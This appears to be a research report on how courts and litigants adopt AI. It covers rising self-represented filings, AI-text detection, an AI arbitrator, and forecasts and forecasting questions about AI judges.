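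Two other studies find the same rise. *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.3 per cent before generative AI became widespread to 16.9 per cent afterwards. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that self-represented cases in 89 districts grew 62 per cent from 2019 to 2025, while cases with lawyers fell 3 per cent. All three studies rely on official records of the same courts, so their agreement confirms the rise but gives little evidence of its cause.

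Reports from elsewhere are less systematic. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings brought by self-represented people in its 2025–26 financial year, up from 477, but did not attribute the rise to AI (EconoTimes, *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants*, 2026). American state courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022. Contract disputes drove the increase, and court administrators don't know whether AI was involved (Law360, *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*).

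### How much of the rise is due to AI?

The main rival to AI as an explanation for the rise in self-represented filings is financial hardship. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to rising consumer debt and defaults, and notes that nobody has proved AI to be the cause. Self-represented filings also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, but by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, whereas the 2025 figure is 79 per cent above the earlier average. Debt could explain an increase in foreclosure cases, but it is a poor explanation for an increase in civil rights complaints.

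Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged AI text in 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Among 800 complaints from before ChatGPT's release, it flagged one.

That helps answer one objection in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, that detectors often flag human writing. Its other objection, that paraphrasing can hide AI text from detectors, is harder to answer. In one test, paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent, so the true share of AI-assisted complaints could be much higher.

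Results also depend on a detector's settings, and one described in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California. The researchers then calibrated their method on filings with invented citations, which almost certainly involved AI, and found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the county's 2026 complaints that they examined. That figure excludes debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

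From 2023 to 2025, federal courts received about 100,000 self-represented cases, some 31,000 more than the earlier average would imply, or 31 per cent of the total. *The New Pro Se* detects AI drafting in 13.9 per cent of the complaints it tested from two of the fastest-growing categories, excluding those on standard forms. By a rough calculation, a share that size would account for less than half of the rise, even if nobody would have filed those complaints without AI. Either detectors miss a lot of AI use, including by people who ask a chatbot for advice and then fill in a form, or something else is also bringing people to court.

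AI has very probably contributed, because the timing, the kinds of case and the text all fit, but nobody has shown how much. Shah and Levy don't claim a causal effect, because everyone got access to the chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group.

Easier filing has not yet led to more success. *The New Pro Se* finds that complaints flagged for AI use don't win more often than others, and that judges dismiss them more often and earlier. These complaints come disproportionately from first-time litigants, so the result doesn't show that AI made their cases worse.

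### Faster courts and cheaper filing

If a court receives and closes 1,000 cases a year and has 500 waiting, AI that lets its judges close 5 per cent more would shrink the queue by 50 a year and clear it in ten years. But if filings also rose by 14 per cent, the amount by which federal civil filings in 2025 exceeded their earlier average, the court would receive 1,140 cases a year and close 1,050. The queue would then grow by 90 a year, even though the tool worked just as well.

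Shorter waits can also attract cases. Some people with a good claim don't sue because a ruling would take years, and they may do so if courts become faster. This benefits them, but their cases take up some of the capacity that would otherwise reduce the backlog. The size of this effect in courts that use AI is unknown.

Litigants can also adopt AI faster than courts. Anyone can ask a chatbot to draft a complaint, while a court has to approve a tool, buy it and train its staff, and only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships. Shah and Levy find that self-represented cases are not finishing any faster than before, and that each now generates 38 per cent more log entries in its first six months. Some of those entries are motions that a judge has to read.

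The extra work gives courts a stronger reason to use AI themselves. Speakers at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described state judges who faced more than 100 cases on some mornings, with three-quarters of litigants lacking a lawyer (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). Filings and court use of AI will therefore tend to rise together, and comparing them can't show which caused the other. The best evidence that AI speeds up court work comes from trials such as the one in Fortaleza, and it covers single tasks, not the backlog of cases.

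### What consent changes in private arbitration

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to let someone other than a judge decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. At launch it handled construction disputes in which both sides agreed to a decision based on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs.

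In the arbitration, the software proposes who wins, which goes a step further than Shenzhen's system, where the judge is supposed to decide before the model writes the reasons. This is easier to justify because the parties consented to the procedure and gave up their claim to a public judge. They also agreed to do without live witnesses, so the dispute is the written kind that Posner and Saran found language models handle well.

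Consent to arbitration also makes mistakes harder to correct. American courts can set aside an award for fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but generally not because the arbitrator got the law wrong, whereas an appeal court would review a judge's legal error. Consent is also weaker when a company puts an arbitration clause in a standard contract that a customer signs without reading.

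The association kept a human in charge even though the constitutional rules on judges don't bind it. It may have done so to reassure customers, to catch errors, or because the losing party could use the lack of human approval as a new argument against an award in court. The caution of public courts is therefore not the only reason for human sign-off. Parties who consent to a supervised AI arbitrator haven't consented to informal use of AI, and *Judge AI* notes that some arbitrators already use ordinary chatbots.

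### Breadth, frequency and depth

Private access to chatbots seems to determine how many judges try AI. This explains why use spread in countries with very different courts, and why it often came before the rules. The range of tools that courts themselves provide depends more on whether a central body can supply them and whether files are electronic. Backlogs give courts another reason to adopt AI, but India's experience suggests that they can't make up for the lack of a central supplier or electronic files.

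How often people use a tool seems to depend on whether it saves them time. Training helps judges find the tasks where it does, and output that is easy to check keeps verification from using up the time saved. The evidence is strongest for training, because of the trial in Pakistan. The explanation also fits Shenzhen's small-loan judges, who had little use for their court's system.

How deeply courts formally adopt AI depends mainly on law and on who answers for errors, and much less on what AI can do. Models have improved enormously since 2023, yet courts still assign contested decisions to a human, and so does the arbitration association. In practice, however, a judge with too many cases can let a capable chatbot do most of the deciding without breaking any visible rule, and better models make this more tempting. The formal limits are therefore likely to last longer than the limits on what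 judges do in practice.

Comparisons within one country could test these conclusions better than a table of eight jurisdictions. Brazil's state courts work under the same national rules and all take new cases electronically, but differ in their tools and training. If courts that train their staff use AI more often, but not for tasks closer to the decision, that would support the distinction between frequency and depth of use. The CNJ could check this with the usage statistics that 14 courts already produce.

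## What court adoption implies for AI forecasts

Forecasters disagree about how quickly new AI abilities change what people do at work. Some expect institutions to need decades, while others expect capable AI to spread within years or bypass institutions that hesitate. Courts are useful for comparing these views because they are cautious institutions, yet the people in them can use a chatbot without asking permission.

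### Decades or years?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), they argue that separate limits apply to how fast people can develop new methods, build products on them and adopt those products, and that these limits are strictest where mistakes have serious consequences. They listed about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, including criminal risk scores. Most used decades-old statistical techniques.

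Scott Alexander and colleagues replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It was published by the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most careful users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital buys prediction software after long meetings and a contract, but a doctor can consult ChatGPT today. They also expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years.

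Neither side has published figures for courts. The predictions below are inferred from their arguments.

| | If institutions set the pace | If AI goes around them | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who have tried AI | Many, since trying it costs little | Nearly all, soon | 62% of US federal judges who replied |
| Judges who use it weekly | Slow growth over many years | A majority within a few years | 22% of the same judges |
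| Who decides contested cases | Judges, with real checks | Judges on paper, increasingly software in practice | Judges on paper, practice mostly unknown |

Alexander's argument explains how judges began using chatbots. Virginia's risk score came into statewide use eight years after the legislature requested it. Padilla quoted ChatGPT in a ruling two months after the chatbot's release, without any official having to buy anything.

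Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion", and that what counts is how long people use a tool and what for. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. The gap between the 62 and 22 per cent figures for federal judges fits this pattern.

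But how often AI is used can't settle the dispute, because a single use can matter a great deal. Alexander and colleagues point out that an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. On courts, the two views therefore differ most about how deeply judges rely on AI, and there is the least evidence on that. In Pakistan, judges left the decision, the reasoning or the whole draft to JudgeGPT in 18 per cent of conversations. This partly supports Alexander's side, although those judges were volunteers using a tool their own academy had given them.

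The claim that aggressive users set the pace is weaker for courts than for companies. A slow company can lose customers to a faster one, but a creditor in Munich can't take a claim to Shenzhen. Pressure on courts comes from the people who sue. Arbel (2025), a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that courts can't win by fighting litigants' use of AI and should adopt it themselves, and roughly estimates that litigation will grow two- to fivefold. American federal civil filings in 2025 were only 14 per cent above their earlier average, far short of that.

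Private arbitration is the other way to bypass the courts. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) promotes automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap, though its title suggests a commercial interest. In the American Arbitration Association's version, a human still signs each award.

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to law. They predict an arms race in which both sides use AI to file more, until judges' time becomes the bottleneck. Judges could then take longer over each case or delegate more of it. Docket entries per self-represented case in American federal courts have grown, which is consistent with the predicted increase in filing. Curl and colleagues want humans to keep judging, but they call this a normative position, so forecasters should keep it separate from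 the prediction.

Both sides qualify their forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but add that institutions need serious reform. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. On the other side, Alexander and colleagues name AI companies, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most. Courts aren't on the list, so slow adoption by courts would be weak evidence against their wider forecast.

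### Published forecasts about AI judges

In October 2020, before ChatGPT was released, the AI writer and speaker Terence Mauri predicted that machines would read defendants' body language and detect dishonesty with 99.9 per cent accuracy. He expected them to be the norm in most criminal and civil hearings in England and Wales by 2070 (Euro Weekly News, *Robots that can detect guilt will replace human judges by 2070*, 2020).

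In March 2021 Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, asked its users what percentage of Mauri's claims about robot judges would prove correct. The median answer from 22 forecasters is 7.7 per cent, which is the share of Mauri's predictions they expect to come true, not the chance of robot judges. Someone who was sure that AI would judge cases by 2070 could still give a low figure because they doubted his predictions about lie detection. The question closes in December 2070, so nobody will learn much from it soon.

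In November 2020 Tania Sourdin, the dean of Newcastle University Law School in Australia, told a conference that judges in lower courts were "likely to be phased out", according to the University of Newcastle's *Robots don black cap for lower court judges* (2020). Sourdin expected computers to decide simple civil cases, but not family or criminal ones. Latvia's law on simple debts suggests that Sourdin picked the right kind of case. But the forecast had no date, so it can't be proved wrong.

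Senior judges' forecasts have been just as vague. John Roberts, the US chief justice, wrote in 2023 that human judges would "be around for a while" and, in a passage that Ferrari and colleagues quote, that AI would significantly affect their work, particularly in trial courts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026), who heads civil justice in England and Wales, expects AI to be used in every aspect of judges' work. This forecast partly reflects what the courts there intend, and it could come true without AI deciding any cases.

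Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, has a more precise question: *Will the Brazilian judiciary introduce some kind of AI jurisdiction before 2030?* An optional AI court would count. The probability was 56 per cent in January 2025, according to an earlier copy of the page, and 49 per cent that October. The rules exclude a system in which AI makes every decision but courts present them as a judge's own. A reply in the comments also excludes software that checks whether a case falls under a binding precedent, which is close to what VICTOR does.

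The market price of 49 per cent looks much too high, and it was never strong evidence because fewer than twenty people had traded on the question. Brazil's Resolution 615 bans systems whose results a human can't review, so the National Council of Justice (CNJ) would probably have to rewrite its rules and a court would have to open the new procedure, all by the end of 2029. Latvia shows that a state can automate simple debt cases when it wants to, which is a reason not to put the chance near zero. A forecast of about 10 per cent is easier to defend.

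Another market, Manifold's *First jobs to be replaced by AI?*, had ten traders and put the chance of American judges being replaced by 2040 at 32 per cent. It resolves yes only if software performs the core duties of at least 60 per cent of judges' posts without direct human involvement. It would still resolve no if chatbots drafted every ruling and judges signed them. Curl and colleagues also think the US Constitution probably requires human judges in the federal courts. The 32 per cent estimate seems too high as well, though 2040 is far enough away that nobody should be very confident.

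The source used to settle a forecasting question can mislead as badly as the question's wording. The Nation (2026) reported in April that Estonia was using AI judges for small claims, four years after the ministry denied it. If a question about whether any country had AI judges had relied on reports in reputable magazines, it could have resolved yes because of a system that never existed.

### One survey, three answers

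The same article in The Nation counts a judge who looks up a word with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as "using AI". It notes that other people would reserve the term "AI justice" for computers that issue final rulings. Most questions about "judges using AI" don't specify which kind of use they mean.

Suppose a forecasting site had asked in early 2025 what share of US federal judges would be using AI by December, without defining "using". The Northwestern survey would have supported an answer of 62 per cent (ever used it at work), 22 per cent (daily or weekly) or 2 per cent (to make decisions). A forecast of 20 per cent would have been close by the second definition and about ten times too high by the third.

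A better version has three questions that begin the same way: "In the first random-sample survey of active US federal judges conducted in 2027 with at least 100 replies, what percentage of respondents will say that, in the past twelve months, they..."

| Measure | Ending of the question | Nearest figure, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | "...used a generative AI tool at least once in their judicial work?" | 62% |
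| Frequency | "...used one in most working weeks?" | 22% |
| Depth | "...asked one how to decide an issue in a pending case, before deciding it themselves?" | 2% to 4.5% |

The 2025 figures are only rough starting points, because the Northwestern survey set no time limit and worded its questions more loosely.

Each part of the opening prevents a specific dispute. "Those who answer" matters because most judges ignore surveys, so a question about all judges could never be settled. "They" excludes clerks, who need a separate question. The site should also cancel the question if nobody runs such a survey by the end of 2027, since resolving it as "no" would make the result depend on whether researchers got funding.

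The depth question will remain the weakest because it relies on judges admitting to something many rules forbid. Where a court has logs, a question about the logs would be better. In Pakistan, for example, forecasters could ask whether the share of a judge's conversations that request a decision, 8 per cent in the trial, will exceed 15 per cent after two years.

Even in a carefully written question, a small phrase can change a forecast. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI be capable of substituting for a high-quality criminal defense lawyer before 2030?*, one trader wrote that they would bet yes if the conditions didn't include "represent them in court".

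### Two points and a curve

With two surveys in hand, it is tempting to draw a curve through them. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of judges using AI at time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is when use reaches half the ceiling. Two surveys can't determine three unknowns (K, r and t₀), so the forecaster has to guess one, nearly always the ceiling.

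Suppose 10 per cent of judges used AI weekly in December 2024 (an invented figure) and 20 per cent in December 2025 (close to the Northwestern result). On a logistic curve, the ratio of users to remaining potential users, A / (K − A), grows by the same factor every year.

If the ceiling on adoption is 100 per cent, the ratio of adoption so far to adoption still to come rises from 10/90 to 20/80 in a year, a factor of 2.25 (r = 0.81). If the ceiling is 30 per cent, perhaps because the tools suit only some kinds of case, the ratio rises from 10/20 to 20/10, a factor of 4 (r = 1.39). Both curves pass exactly through both points.

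| December | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10% | 10% |
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 36% | 27% |
| 2027 | 56% | 29% |
| 2028 | 74% | 30% |
| 2030 | 94% | 30% |

The forecasts are 9 percentage points apart after one year and 64 apart after five. A survey of 112 judges has a margin of error of about 9 points, so a 2026 survey of that size could barely distinguish between them. The estimated ceiling is also sensitive to small differences in the 2026 result. Combined with the two earlier results, a figure of 30 per cent would imply a ceiling of 40 per cent, while 33 per cent would imply 57 per cent.

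Averaging the two curves for 2030 gives 62 per cent, a figure that appears on neither curve. Publishing both forecasts with a probability for each is more honest.

The ceiling is especially uncertain in courts because it differs between measures and can move. Almost every judge may eventually try a chatbot, but weekly use depends on how many judges have work that the tool speeds up, and it didn't speed up the work of Shenzhen's small-loan judges. The law limits how far courts can openly let software decide, and a parliament can raise that limit in one vote. A logistic curve also never falls, but the effect of Kentucky's risk score shrank by more than half while the score stayed mandatory.

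Real surveys are also rarely as comparable as the invented ones. The ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* reports that fewer than 10 per cent of courts in a 2024 Thomson Reuters Institute survey used generative AI or planned to within a year. The 2025 edition found 34 per cent, and the 2026 edition, which asked a different question, found just over 10. A trend line through the first two results would have risen steeply, and the third would have looked like a collapse.

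### Courts and other cautious parts of the state

Government office workers seem to use AI more than judges do. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Among the federal judges who replied to the Northwestern survey, 5 per cent used it daily and 22 per cent at least weekly, so the employees' rate is at least twice as high. Differences between the samples may exaggerate the gap, but it is wide enough that forecasters shouldn't use judges' adoption of AI to predict adoption in offices. The OECD found that governments made only limited use of generative AI, which suggests that in offices, as in courts, staff adopted AI faster than their institutions did.

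Medicine looks more like the courts, in that both used AI widely for paperwork and much less for work close to the decision. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Alexander's figure, that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, comes from a different study. The two sides' wording differs here too, since "clinical decisions" can cover far more than diagnosis. These figures are at least two years old, and doctors may use AI quite differently now.

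Doctors can learn that a diagnosis was wrong when the patient gets worse, but a court may never learn that a ruling was bad. Doctors could therefore find out sooner when to trust AI, so its use in tasks close to the final decision may grow faster in medicine than in courts.

Evidence on policing is weaker. The Manifold market *Will a LLM-based AI be used for a law enforcement decision before 2025?* was about whether police anywhere would use a language model to help decide, for example, whom to investigate or arrest. It resolved no in May 2025 because the person who settled it found no documented case. A similar question about a judge's reasoning could have resolved yes in early 2023, because Padilla published the exchange. Police seldom publish their reasons in that form, so part of the difference may come from what courts and police publish.

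Work in tax and benefits offices probably resembles Latvia's debt procedure more than a trial. Many decisions there apply fixed criteria to large numbers of forms, and managers can tell staff to use a system, but a ministry can't tell a judge to. Formal automation should therefore come sooner there than in courts. Courts are a better guide to decisions that a named person must justify to the individual affected, such as removing a child from a family or revoking a professional licence.

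### What should change a forecaster's mind

Another announcement of a court tool should hardly move a forecast, and neither should another experiment in which a model applies the law better than judges, since *Judge AI* and its follow-up have already made that point. These observations should count for much more:

- **Weekly use passes 50 per cent in a repeat of the Northwestern survey by the end of 2027, with a similar response rate.** This would favour rapid spread. A result still below 30 per cent, after two more years of better models, would favour Narayanan and Kapoor.
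- **A legislature lets software decide contested cases with no judge signing.** Latvia's law doesn't go that far, because a debtor can object. Even one such law would mean that the formal ceiling is less solid than it looks, and forecasts for other countries should rise.
- **Judges miss most of the mistakes that a court deliberately plants in AI drafts.** Estimates of depth should then rise even if no law has changed.
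- **Use of a court's tool falls after two or three years while the tool keeps improving.** Logs from Pakistan or Shenzhen could show this. It would suggest that chatbots, like risk scores, can lose their influence once the novelty has gone.
- **Federal filings double.** This would bring Arbel's estimate within reach and make it much harder for courts to keep AI at the edges of their work.
- **AI begins to improve itself and courts still change no faster.** Narayanan has named this as the point at which the slow framework might fail. If court adoption stayed on its old path for several years afterwards, the framework would have survived the test that its critics consider decisive, at least for courts.
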